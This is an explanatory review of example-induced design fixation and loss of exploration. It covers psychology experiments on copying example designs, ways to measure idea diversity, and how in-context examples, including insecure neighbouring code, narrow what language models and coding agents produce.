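# Example-induced fixation and loss of exploration in AI-assisted problem solving

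## What fixation means and how a loss of exploration is measured

Design fixation means sticking to a limited set of ideas during design, often those of an example just seen, and neglecting other solutions. Psychologists and engineers have studied it in people since 1991. Language models now write software, propose products and plan experiments, usually with a lot of earlier work in their context, and researchers have begun to ask whether that work narrows the range of what the models produce.

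*A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design* (Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment with engineering academics at a 2008 workshop. They spent 45 minutes devising machines to shell peanuts in places such as Haiti, with no electricity available. One group of twelve received a drawing of a gasoline-powered press, a poor design for the purpose because it was costly, hard to control and unable to separate the nuts from the shells. Although all the participants had the training to see these flaws, the twelve proposed gasoline engines more often than the nine who worked from the brief alone. They also reused more of the drawing's features and came up with fewer ideas. Another ten people received the same drawing together with analogies and a list of energy sources meant to reduce its influence, and they reused fewer of its features than the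 twelve did.

Language models do much the same with code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) cut passages out of real C and C++ programs and asked coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files, to write the missing code. Each program also contained code that did a similar job. The researchers prepared two versions of every program, with the same task in both, and varied only whether the similar code contained the safeguard that the missing passage needed, such as a check that data fits the memory reserved for it. Across twenty pairs, with five attempts at each version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91.0% of attempts when the similar code had the safeguard and in 42.0% when it didn't.

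This weakness has been known since at least 2021, when *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reported that Codex, an early code-writing model, produced more bugs after a buggy prompt, even when the instructions asked for correct code.

### Fixation, mental set and exploration

Jansson and Smith coined the term "design fixation" in 1991, after student designers repeated the flaws of solutions they had seen in pictures. They defined it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits the output of conceptual design. In *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso (2017) defined it more widely, as a restricted exploration of the possible designs caused by an unconscious bias from earlier experience, knowledge or assumptions. They did not require the restriction to do harm, since harm is a separate judgement.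 The word "unconscious" has no clear counterpart in a language model, but restricted exploration does, and researchers can measure it. Exploration here means trying kinds of solution that differ from those already seen or tried.

Design fixation is related to an older concept, the Einstellung effect, or mental set, which the psychologist Luchins demonstrated in 1942. In the Einstellung effect, a person keeps using a method that worked on earlier problems even when a simpler or better one is available. This effect comes from past success, whereas an example can cause design fixation without ever having worked. People in Knoxville, for instance, could fixate on the gasoline press without seeing it shell a peanut.

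Some writers use "fixation" broadly for any repetitive output from a model. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) applies it to recurring themes and reliance on high-frequency words. In one case, a participant asked ChatGPT for a pet area suited to working from home, and ChatGPT kept offering suggestions that fitted an office chair. The earlier conversation or the model's general tendencies may have caused this, and only repeating the request in a fresh session could distinguish the two. Example-induced fixation is a narrower concept. It refers to a reduction in the range of solutions produced, measured against a control that had the same task without the example.

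### What can act as an example in a prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, based on all the text before it, which is called the prompt or context. Everything from earlier in a session, meaning one continuous conversation or run, stays in the prompt. A working agent's prompt therefore holds several kinds of material, and the model uses all of it to predict the next token, whether or not the user meant it as a pattern to follow.

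In-context examples are solved cases or sample answers that a user deliberately puts in the prompt. Researchers call a prompt with such examples "few-shot" and one without them "zero-shot". People add examples because they often help, and *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that relevant, correct ones can substantially reduce the bugs in a model's code. But examples can also mislead a model. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a prompt that contained a worked problem about making two four-digit numbers from the digits 1 to 8, followed by a question about divisibility by 22 that used the same digits. The model reused a rule of thumb from the first problem, splitting the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18, instead of working from what divisibility by 22 requires.

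Instructions can work the same way. *ChatGPT as an inventor* (2024) describes a design challenge in which the prompt listed the machines available in the workshop, and ChatGPT often fixated on the last one. Replacing the list with a general phrase, "fab lab/maker space", fixed this. The distinction between specific and general wording also matters when people ask a model to do research. A starting direction names only a broad area, such as "reweight the data". A seed is an existing idea, paper summary or program that the model receives as material for a new one, so it gives the model far more detail to copy.

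Retrieved material enters the prompt when an agent opens files or looks up papers, as the agents in the experiment by Sun and colleagues did with neighbouring code, which nobody had told them to imitate. The last kind is the model's own earlier output, including its failures. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six small language models a transcript of a failed call to a software tool, followed by an error message. Among four candidate actions, the probability of writing the failed call again rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the much larger models in commercial agents.

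### The same task with and without the example

To attribute a narrowing to an example, a researcher gives the same task twice, once with the example and once without, and compares the results on some measure *M*:

$$\text{effect of the example} = M(\text{task with example}) - M(\text{task alone})$$

People differ and a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so both terms have to be averages over many people or many attempts.

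The twenty C and C++ task pairs do not quite meet this standard, because the tasks depend on the surrounding program and could not exist without related code. The drop from 91.0% to 42.0% therefore compares a flawed example with a sound one, and it cannot show how much the flawed code hurt and how much the sound code helped. A second experiment by Sun and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Agents wrote 96 web applications from scratch, either with no other code present or beside finished applications that the task did not require. Across three agents, flawed applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points on average, and sound ones raised it by 4.4. Both effects are much smaller than the 49-point drop in the first experiment, and the benefit is at least as large as the harm.

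The researchers also tried neighbours whose flaws could not apply to the task. These made only small and inconsistent differences, which is evidence against the idea that extra text of any sort degrades the work. When the researchers asked the agents why the insecure C and C++ code looked as it did, 76.5% of the explanations cited another passage with a similar flaw. This supports the same conclusion, but explanations given after the fact are weak evidence of a cause, so the controlled comparison is the main evidence.

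People in a control group who see no example can also fixate, on their own first idea. In *Design fixation from initial examples*, Leahy, Daly and colleagues (2020) had half of a large group of beginning engineers study an example while the other half produced a first design of their own. Those who started from their own design stuck to it more closely than the others stuck to the example. An experiment can therefore find no difference in overall variety between the groups because both have narrowed, each around a different starting point.

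Counts of ideas also need careful interpretation. People who have seen an example tend to produce fewer ideas, usually explained by the example constraining them. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues offer the alternative explanation that people without an example describe their ideas in less detail, which leaves time for more of them.

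### Four outcomes that can move apart

Studies use the word "fixation" for four different things. One is copying, which means reusing the example's features. Linsey and colleagues split their example, a press, into eight component ideas and counted how often each participant used them. The control group also scored above zero, because some of the ideas are sensible enough that people think of them without seeing the example. Only use above the control group's level therefore counts as copying.

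Novelty describes a single idea relative to a reference set. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured it as an idea's distance from the ideas that models produce under plain prompts. Diversity describes a whole set of ideas and depends on how far apart they are. If an unusual example makes every answer unusual in the same way, each answer is novel but the set is not diverse. A similar pattern appears between models in the *IDEAFix* results, where Qwen3 scored higher on novelty than Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 but lower than all three on diversity.

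The fourth outcome is quality, which can be measured by the average idea or by the best one. Someone who will develop only one idea out of a hundred cares about the best, and a pool with a mediocre average may still contain an excellent idea. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises research on design contests, which found that average quality is higher and originality lower when entrants can see the leading submissions than when they cannot. These findings don't show which kind of contest produces the better winner.

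In a meta-analysis of design studies, *Fixation or inspiration?*, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) found that people who received examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories, but their ideas were more novel. Quality rose with the degree of copying. The same examples would therefore appear harmful or helpful depending on whether a study measured only categories or only novelty.

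### Within one session and between sessions

Diversity also depends on whose ideas go into the set. Within-session diversity is how much the ideas from one person or one model session vary. Between-session diversity is how much the ideas from separate people or sessions differ from one another. If ten sessions each return the same ten varied ideas, every user sees a varied list, but the ten users together have only ten ideas instead of a possible hundred. If each session instead keeps to a single theme that no other session uses, each list is narrow but the combined set is broad.

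Giving every session the same example is likely to make their ideas more similar. Using a different example for each session could increase the differences between sessions while narrowing the range of ideas within each one.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, measure diversity between sessions separately from diversity within a session. They asked people and models for ten fitness product ideas, one at a time. To measure between-session diversity, they compared only the first idea from each session, since no earlier idea in the session could have constrained it. To measure within-session diversity, they counted the new categories that each further idea added and fitted a straight line to the running total. A flatter slope means more fixation. The distinction matters because default model sessions resembled one another far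 more than people's did, while each covered about as wide a range as one person's.

### Measures of diversity

The commonest measure starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings are supposed to get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings serves as their similarity, with 1 for the same direction. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, define the distance between ideas *i* and *j* as one minus this similarity, and average it over all pairs in a set of *n* ideas:

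$$d_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big), \qquad D_{\text{pair}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

An average over pairs can hide duplicates. Take four ideas that form two identical pairs, with a distance of 0.9 between the pairs. Two of the six distances are 0 and four are 0.9, so the mean is 0.6. Four distinct ideas, each 0.6 from every other, get the same score. For this reason Ibrahim and colleagues also report the mean distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour:

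$$D_{\text{nn}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_{j \neq i} d_{ij}$$

It comes to 0 for the first set and 0.6 for the second.

A more serious problem is that embedding similarity depends on wording as well as meaning. Deng and colleagues give two pairs of fitness ideas as examples. Two people proposed eating plenty of fruit every day, and because they worded it differently, their near-identical ideas have a similarity of only 0.37. A model proposed a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which score 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and a companion app. As distances, the figures are 0.63 and 0.29, so the measure places the two fruit ideas more than twice as far apart as the two different products. People vary their wording more than models do, which biases any comparison of the two. In this study, embeddings ranked the conditions in the same order as a measure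 based on meaning, but they made the gap in collective diversity between people and the default model look two to three times as large.

The alternative is to sort ideas into categories and count how many the set covers. If *C*(*x*) is the group of categories that idea *x* belongs to, the count is

$$T = \left| \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i) \right|$$

Deng and colleagues gave each fitness idea one label for its industry context, one for the psychological need it serves and one for its product form, using 28 labels in all. For example, a coaching subscription for cardio and smart equipment for strength might both be meant to help users see progress. Together, these two ideas cover five labels (two contexts, one need and two forms), and they differ on two of the three dimensions.

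Such counts depend on the list of categories. The researchers started with a list of 21 labels and revised it by hand. A finer list would have given higher counts. Larger sets also cover more categories by chance, so a fair comparison uses sets of equal size.

A count takes no notice of how evenly the ideas are spread. Shannon entropy does. Let a method family be a class of solutions that share one basic approach, and let *p*ₖ be the share of agents at work on family *k*. Then

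$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose nine agents attack one research problem. If each pursues a different family, every share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, the highest value nine agents can reach. If seven pursue one family and two another, it is

$$H = -\tfrac{7}{9}\log_2\tfrac{7}{9} - \tfrac{2}{9}\log_2\tfrac{2}{9} = 0.28 + 0.48 = 0.76 \text{ bits}$$

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of families: nine in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. A split of five and four would also cover two families, but it has an entropy of 0.99 bits. The maximum entropy grows with the number of families, so some studies divide the entropy by the logarithm of that number to get a value between 0 and 1. Ibrahim and colleagues do this with clusters of embeddings instead of families, which makes the measure sensitive to wording again.

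Entropy treats all families as equally distant, so two variants of one statistical trick count as much as two unrelated approaches if someone classifies them separately. The result can therefore depend heavily on where that person draws the boundaries. In the last example, without any change in what the agents did, merging the two families would lower the entropy to zero, and splitting the larger one into seven would raise it to 2.95 bits.

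## Experiments on people who are shown example solutions

### From water jars to coffee cups

Luchins demonstrated the Einstellung effect by asking people to measure out amounts of water with three jars, A, B and C, of known sizes. According to Smith's *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, people usually discover early in a series of ten such problems that the rule B − A − 2C works, and then apply it to all of them. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the rule works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but filling A and pouring off C is much simpler and also leaves 20. People who have the rule in mind tend to miss the simpler solution. They can also get stuck when the rule stops working, as it does with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, even though A − C solves that problem.

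An experimenter can easily tell when somebody is stuck on a water-jar problem, because it has a correct answer. Jansson and Smith studied design briefs, which have many possible answers, so they looked for copying instead. In their 1991 experiments, senior mechanical engineering students worked alone to design a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. Some also received a picture of an existing solution. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso explain that the pictures deliberately included bad features, such as ones that contradicted the brief. Reusing a feature that the brief rules out is harder to explain as a considered choice than reusing a good one, which the student may have recognised as good.

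The researchers counted how many designs each student produced and how many of these shared particular features with the picture. For the bicycle rack, they looked for a mounting on top of the car, suction cups and tyre railings. For the coffee cup, they looked for straws and mouthpieces, and also counted the cups that would leak. The groups were small. In the measuring-cup experiment, 16 students saw the picture and 15 did not.

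Students who saw a picture produced about as many designs as the others but used its features more often, even when they were instructed to avoid a particular feature. They also copied omissions. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) point out in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* that the example measuring cup, for instance, had no overflow device, and students who had seen it tended to leave one out. A further experiment, with thirteen professional engineers, also found fixation.

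### Toys and imaginary creatures

These results did not show why people copied. Someone who has seen one way to solve a practical problem may struggle to think of another, or may assume that the experimenter wants designs like the picture. Smith and colleagues tested both ideas with tasks that had almost no practical requirements. Psychology students had 20 minutes to invent toys and another 20 to invent creatures for an uninhabited, Earth-like planet. The experimenters asked for as many new and different ideas as possible and ruled out anything that already existed.

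Before each task, some students looked at three examples for 90 seconds and then handed them back. The example creatures looked different from one another, but all had four legs, two antennae and a tail. The example toys all used a ball and electronics and involved a lot of physical activity. Among the 94 students in the first experiment, each shared creature feature appeared on average in 11% of the creatures by students who saw no examples and 24% of those by students who saw them. For toys, the figures were 22% and 35%. These differences are roughly 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. Both groups produced about three ideas per task, so the examples changed the content of the ideas without reducing their number.

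The second experiment, with 91 students, put 23 minutes between some of the examples and the task. Students' creatures shared the examples' features 42% of the time straight after viewing and 26% of the time after the delay. This drop is not clear evidence of forgetting, because the control group's figure also fell, from 19% when students did the creature task first to 10% when they did it second. Students who saw examples therefore exceeded the control group by 23 percentage points without the delay and 16 with it, and the difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant.

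In the third experiment, 80 students invented only creatures. One group was shown the examples, warned that such examples restrict creativity, and asked to make their ideas as different as possible. Another was told that the examples were among the best ideas so far and that similar ones were preferred. The figures below are the percentages of creatures with each feature.

| Group (20 students each) | Antennae | Tail | Four legs | Average |
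|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 20 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| Examples only | 21 | 34 | 20 | 25 |
| Examples, asked to differ | 23 | 53 | 22 | 33 |
| Examples, asked to resemble | 31 | 62 | 39 | 44 |

If students had copied because they thought they were supposed to, asking them to differ from the examples should have reduced the copying, and asking them to resemble the examples should have changed little. Neither happened, and Smith and colleagues concluded that people remember the examples and copy them without intending to. The data support a narrower claim. Students asked to differ copied more than the control group mainly by adding tails, which are also common in real animals. They used antennae only slightly more often. With 20 students in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from asking students to differ, although the measured difference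 went the other way.

The basic effect has held up well in similar tasks. *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity* (Marsh et al., 1996) reports three more experiments, and the effect appeared in all of them. Counting only the features people copy from examples can understate the effect. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999), the features that the examples shared all related to hostility. People who saw these examples gave their own creations hostile features that none of the examples had, so they had picked up the theme as well as the specific features.

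### Failed replications and the designer's training

Design tasks gave less consistent results. A group at the University of Sydney tried to repeat Jansson and Smith's findings and mostly failed. Where a picture did seem to influence people's designs, the resemblance was closely related to how familiar they were with existing solutions. A person who has seen many roof racks may draw one even without being shown a picture. The Sydney participants also differed from Jansson and Smith's in discipline and experience, which made the failure hard to interpret.

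In *Fixation Effects*, Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) chose one of the original problems that let them control for familiarity. They recruited designers with the same discipline and experience level as the original participants, along with designers from other disciplines, and added a second example picture. Clear fixation appeared only when designers from the original discipline saw the original picture. That picture had no effect on the other designers, and the second picture had no effect on anyone.

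The researchers mainly suggested that an example fixates people when it relies on principles from their own training. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) review this work in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* and add that the Sydney participants mostly copied an example's general principle, not its physical details. The suggestion about training makes sense because a mechanical engineer who sees a familiar mechanism knows how to develop it further, while someone from another field may see only an odd-looking object. On this account, expertise makes fixation more likely, at least for examples from the expert's own field.

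Later results are less consistent. Purcell and Gero reported in 1996 that mechanical engineering students fixated and industrial design students did not, and they suggested that industrial designers learn to produce as many novel ideas as they can. But Cardoso and Badke-Schaub (2009), in *Idea Fixation in Design*, found clear copying among industrial design students. Chrysikou and Weisberg had also found copying in 2005 among psychology undergraduates with no design training, who reproduced the physical features of pictures. So people can copy without design training, although training may affect what they copy. Perttula and Liikkanen think that the psychology students copied physical details because they knew little about design.

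### Features that people would have used anyway

An example and a new design may share a feature just because the feature is an obvious one. In *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly asked 303 first-year engineering students for ways to avoid replacing children's bicycles with larger ones as the children grow. Some students saw an example, a telescopic bicycle with extendable parts. Among those who saw it and received no instructions about it, 36% of ideas contained at least one of its structural features. The figure was also 36% among students who had seen no example, so the shared features alone are not evidence of copying.

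Other students saw a modular bicycle with parts of various sizes that could be swapped. Its structural features were rarer, appearing in only 12% of the control group's ideas. Rare features make a better test of copying because few people will think of them independently. Measuring common features can hide an example's effect, or exaggerate it if there is no control group.

Perttula and Liikkanen examined a different difficulty with counting categories in a study of sixteen mechanical engineering students. Each student had 20 minutes to think up devices that would water house plants during a holiday. Eight of them received four very different examples, including an electric pump and a slowly melting block of ice, with instructions not to replicate them. The researchers broke every idea into four functions (supplying water, regulating its flow, moving it and providing energy) and sorted the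 solutions to each function into categories.

The two groups covered almost the same number of categories, 12.9 per person with examples and 13.0 without. No category from the examples appeared significantly more often in the group that had seen them. The groups differed clearly on only one measure, the number of new categories, which was 6.0 for students with examples and 13.0 for those without. Perttula and Liikkanen concluded that the examples had used up some of the easy ideas in advance, rather than drawing people towards them. They call this the sampling probability effect.

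That result depends on subtracting the examples' categories from the totals of the students given the examples but not from the control group's, although the control group had used many of the same categories. The comparison is reasonable for a manager who already has four designs and wants to know how much a team will add. It doesn't show that the students given examples searched a narrower range, and the overall totals suggest that they did not. Eight people per group is too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

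The students talked aloud while they worked, so the researchers could also look for benefits from the examples. Thirteen times, a student referred to an example just before coming up with a new kind of solution. These solutions made up about a quarter of all the new solutions in that group.

The bicycle experiment does contain evidence of a narrower search, but in the kinds of ideas students produced rather than in the features of their bicycles. The example had little effect on the number of bicycles but eliminated most of the alternatives to a bicycle. Students who saw the modular bicycle without further instructions produced 36 bicycles and 4 other ideas, while the control group, which was about the same size, produced 40 bicycles and 27 other ideas, such as new forms of transport.

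Part of this gap may come from the way students recorded their ideas. The control group wrote many of theirs as text without a drawing, which takes less time. The researchers had also introduced the example as a model of how to present ideas. A separate reanalysis of three experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people without an example recorded more text-only ideas in two of the three. An unconventional idea is often harder to draw than a bicycle, so the expectation of a sketch could have discouraged such ideas even if the picture did not cause fixation.

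### Telling people to copy or not to copy

Each student who saw an example bicycle was forbidden to use its features, asked to avoid them, given no instruction, encouraged to use them, or required to use them. With the modular bicycle, students given no instruction used an average of 0.15 of its features per idea. Encouragement raised the average to 1.00, and the requirement raised it to 1.43. The average was 0.12 under the ban and 0.30 when students were asked to avoid the features, but neither differed reliably from the average with no instruction.

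This result must have a different explanation from Smith and colleagues' seemingly similar finding that people can follow an instruction to copy but not an instruction to avoid copying. The control group used 0.36 of the example's features per idea without seeing the example, so there was no excess copying for a ban to remove. The ban also mentioned only those features, so someone who drew a completely different bicycle had obeyed it, even though the narrowing in this experiment consisted mainly of drawing bicycles.

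Earlier studies disagree about whether such instructions work. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, Chrysikou and Weisberg found that pointing out an example's flaws was not enough, but that telling people to avoid repeating those flaws reduced copying. An instruction also reduced copying in a 2010 study by Yilmaz and colleagues, but not in earlier studies by Jansson and Smith and, in 2007, by Perttula and Sipilä. Differences in the wording of the instructions and in access to the example may explain some of the disagreement. Perttula and Liikkanen describe work by Landau and colleagues in which people copied less when the experimenters made them pay more attention to where their ideas came from, including by leaving the examples in view. In the creature experiments, the examples were out of sight during the task, so students could not check their drawings against them.

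An example can also lead people to avoid the approach it shows. Students who saw the telescopic bicycle produced fewer telescopic ideas, and more modular ones, than students who saw the modular bicycle. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that some students deliberately looked for something else, perhaps because they considered the example's approach already taken. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, so it needs to be tested separately.

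### Pictures and written descriptions

Cardoso and Badke-Schaub gave master's students of industrial design an hour to come up with devices for fetching a book from a shelf above head height. Eight students received only the brief, eight also received a picture of a grabber (a pole with a handle at one end and mechanical fingers at the other), and eight received the brief and a written description of the same grabber. The grabber was a poor solution because its fingers were too thick to fit between tightly packed books.

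| Average per student | Brief only | Picture | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 7.0 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Ideas that extend the arm | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Ideas with a hand tool | 1.9 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Ideas with mechanical clamps | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

The picture group produced more than twice as many ideas with each of these features as the group with only the brief. It also produced 15 devices that gripped books horizontally, the grabber's worst feature, compared with 5 in each of the other groups. The written description produced no significant copying. Cardoso and Badke-Schaub suggest that a picture is more concrete and easier to remember, and that a glance is enough to bring it back to mind. But some students given the description ignored it, and one said they hadn't read it because it would limit their ideas. The experiment may therefore understate how a description affects people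 who read it.

The raw counts also exaggerate the copying, because the picture group had more ideas of every sort. Arm extensions made up 41% of the picture group's ideas and 29% of the brief-only group's, a much smaller relative gap than the averages of 4.7 and 2.0 per student. Excluding arm extensions, the picture group still averaged 6.7 ideas per student, compared with 5.0 in the brief-only group. The difference in total ideas was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. But there is no sign that the copied ideas displaced others, as they appear to have done with the bicycle example.

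### Number, commonness and distance of examples

The meta-analysis by Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan combines experiments as different as these. It found that people who saw examples produced fewer categories of ideas but more novel ones. These findings are compatible if many of the examples were unusual, because people would then explore one uncommon area in depth. An example from the area where everybody already starts would narrow the search without adding novelty.

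The risk of fixation should therefore depend on how common the example is. Perttula and Liikkanen report that in one of their earlier experiments, people copied examples most when the examples contained statistically common ideas. This fits the Sydney group's results on familiar principles and suggests that standard solutions, which are the easiest examples to find, carry a high risk of fixation.

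Adding more examples does not help if they resemble one another. Smith and colleagues showed people three examples, and people copied the features that all three shared. The four plant-watering devices used different principles and did not measurably increase copying. Perttula and Liikkanen argue on theoretical grounds that two or more dissimilar solutions should be enough to stop people from treating one of them as the definition of the problem. Their own result is consistent with this, but the easy task or the instruction not to replicate the examples could also explain it.

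The evidence is less clear about distance, meaning how far an example's subject is from the problem. *Formulating or Fixating* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research as showing generally good effects from novel examples and mostly good effects from diverse sets of them, but mixed or curvilinear effects from distant examples. Curvilinear here means that the benefit does not keep growing with distance.

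### The same examples in a list and on a map

Chan and colleagues also ran their own experiment, where they could measure the quality of every possible answer. They recruited 182 people online and gave each a blank grid of 100 by 100 squares. Every square hid a score between 0 and 100, and participants had 60 clicks to find the highest. High scores formed several separate peaks, so a person who always moved to a slightly better neighbouring square could end up on a minor peak, far from the best one.

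Each participant began with ten example squares and their scores. None of the examples scored above 80, so copying the best one could not win. The participants played twice, once with examples spread widely over the grid and once with examples close together. The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One group saw the examples as coloured points on the grid, another saw them as a list beside the grid, and the third had to open a menu to see more than one example.

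| Layout of the examples | Average best score | Used examples to picture the whole grid | Only small steps in the first 30 clicks of both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the grid | 92.7 | 31% | 5% |
| In a list | 90.4 | 11% | 16% |
| In a menu | 93.4 | 12% | 8% |

People shown the list did worst, although it contained the same information as the points on the grid. When asked how they had used the examples, they most often described picking a promising one and searching around it, and their clicks were consistent with this. People who saw the points on the grid more often tried to work out which regions were good. To do that from a list, they would have had to convert ten pairs of coordinates into positions, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the extra effort put people off.

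The menu group had the highest average score, but 37 of its 61 members never opened the menu. Most of the group therefore worked, in effect, with a single example, and they still outscored the people who saw all ten in a list. No group played the main games without examples, so the experiment cannot show directly that the list was harmful. A practice game without examples provides some indirect evidence. All three groups averaged about 91 in that game, and in the main games the list group's average stayed the same while the other two rose by about two points.

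Widely spread examples led to slightly higher scores than clustered ones, 92.7 against 91.5. The list also seemed to reduce exploration only when the examples were clustered. In that condition, 34% of list users took only small steps for their first 30 clicks, compared with 18% in each of the other groups. With spread examples, the groups did not differ reliably. All these differences in score are small, partly because most people did well. The task is also simpler than design, because each click returned an exact score and nobody had to invent the options.

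### Professional designers and long projects

In a real project, the example is often an industry's established practice. Crilly (2019), in *Creativity and fixation in the real world*, reviews case studies in which designers or historians describe how a product developed. One concerns a British train by the industrial designer Kenneth Grange. Its engineers had always built locomotives and carriages as separate vehicles, which need buffers so that they can push one another around a rail yard. The new train was permanently coupled and didn't need buffers, but the plans still included them. Grange kept asking about the parts that spoiled the train's shape until the engineers realised that they could leave the buffers out. In another case, the engineer Michael French blamed the example of steam turbines for delaying a better gas turbine design by almost a decade.

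Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce fixation that lasts for years and affects everyone in a field. But the case studies have no control group, and Crilly warns that many of the shorter stories are anecdotes that don't indicate what data they are based on. Because the stories are told in hindsight, after somebody has overcome a mistaken assumption, they include few cases where fixation was never noticed, or where people questioned an established design that turned out to be right.

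In the same review, many successful designers developed one or a few ideas in great detail instead of surveying a wide range, which complicates the use of breadth as a measure of good design. A researcher who counted categories of ideas during such a project might mistake persistence for fixation.

Crilly has also interviewed designers at innovation consultancies about how they deal with fixation. They used various formal methods to encourage creative thinking, but Cambridge Network's *Thinking inside the box* reports that reflecting on earlier episodes was the best protection against new ones. This finding is based on the designers' own accounts, not on a comparison of methods.

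Short student tasks have the opposite weakness, because they capture little more than people's first ideas. Students in the bicycle task had ten minutes to write and draw, and those who saw an example averaged about one and a half ideas. Perttula and Liikkanen found in an earlier experiment that people tend to start with the ideas that come to mind most easily and reach less common ones later. Students in their plant-watering task produced around nine ideas each and showed no excess copying, which could mean that fixation wears off as people continue. Fixation could also grow if a team has spent months and a budget on its first idea. Professional designers build and test models, so they would probably discover that a coffee cup leaks. The students stopped at a sketch, so nobody found out whether the copied flaws would have survived a test.

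## Why examples narrow search in people and in language models

People may copy an example because it makes other ideas harder to recall, because they borrow from it without noticing, or because they take it as a hint about what the experimenter wants. For language models, researchers have instead studied how a model infers the task from its prompt, how its internal circuits repeat earlier text, and how its training favours typical answers.

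### Memory and hints in people

Psychologists have studied a memory effect called part-list cueing since 1968. People learn a list of unrelated words, and at the test some people receive a random selection of those words as reminders. They recall fewer of the remaining words than people who receive no reminders.

Lehmer and Bäuml (2018), in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, review three explanations for why reminding people of some words on a list can impair their recall of the rest. Under blocking, the reminders keep coming to mind in place of the other words. Under inhibition, silently recalling the reminders suppresses memory of the others. Under strategy disruption, the reminders interfere with the person's planned order of recall. Each explanation fits some of the results. After a single study session, the impairment persists when the experimenter takes the reminders away, which fits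 inhibition. When people have learned the words as a connected sequence, their recall recovers once the reminders are gone, which fits a disrupted plan. Reminders can also improve recall after a delay. People who had studied a list once recalled more with reminders than without them after 48 hours, probably because the reminders brought back the original learning situation.

Deng and colleagues name part-list cueing as one of two main routes to fixation in people. On this view, an example device acts as a reminder that makes other devices harder to think of, which would explain why students who saw an example bicycle proposed so few alternatives to bicycles. *Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory* reports that the effect also occurs in semantic memory, or general knowledge, which designers rely on more than memorised lists. But recalling a word is different from inventing a device. In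 the creature experiments, students produced as many ideas with examples as without, which is hard to explain if the examples had simply made ideas less accessible.

The other route is unconscious borrowing, in which a person remembers an idea but not where it came from. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises a 2007 experiment by Stark and colleagues, in which people who had improved other people's ideas later claimed more of them as their own, even when asked explicitly about each idea's source. Imagining the ideas had no such effect, so a designer who develops an example further may be at more risk than one who only looks at it. However, the finding concerns how people remember an idea's source, not how they invent new ideas. Deng and colleagues cite closer evidence from a 2008 study by Galinsky and colleagues, in which participants borrowed from examples despite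 instructions not to.

People can also copy an example because they read it as a hint about what is wanted, which involves no failure of memory. A student who sees three creatures with four legs could reasonably conclude that the experimenter chose them because he or she wants four-legged creatures. In the creature experiments, students copied much more when the experimenters said they preferred similar ideas, but no less when they asked for different ones, so hints explain only part of the copying. A hint can also discourage copying, as when students who saw a telescopic bicycle seemed to treat that approach as already taken.

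### How a model infers the task

The hint explanation has a close counterpart in language models. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a model's training text contains many kinds of document. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer which kind it is reading. For example, a prompt might contain "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". The first two lines fit a pattern from biographies, in which a nationality follows a name, so the model continues with "Polish".

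Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a concept and write the model's prediction as

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The model combines the predictions that follow from each possible concept, weighting them by how probable that concept is given the prompt. As examples accumulate, the concept that fits them best gets more of the weight. That helps when the task has one correct pattern, but it narrows the search when the examples are only a few of many acceptable solutions.

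The researchers proved that this process works for simplified training text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models (random processes that move between unobserved states and emit a token at each step). With enough examples, predictions become as accurate as possible, provided that the concepts differ enough. The researchers also trained small models on artificial text with five concepts, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The examples could not teach these models a concept missing from the training text, which suggests that examples mainly select among patterns a model already knows. A few examples sometimes gave worse results than none, which the researchers attribute to the prompt's unfamiliar layout, but accuracy recovered as they added more.

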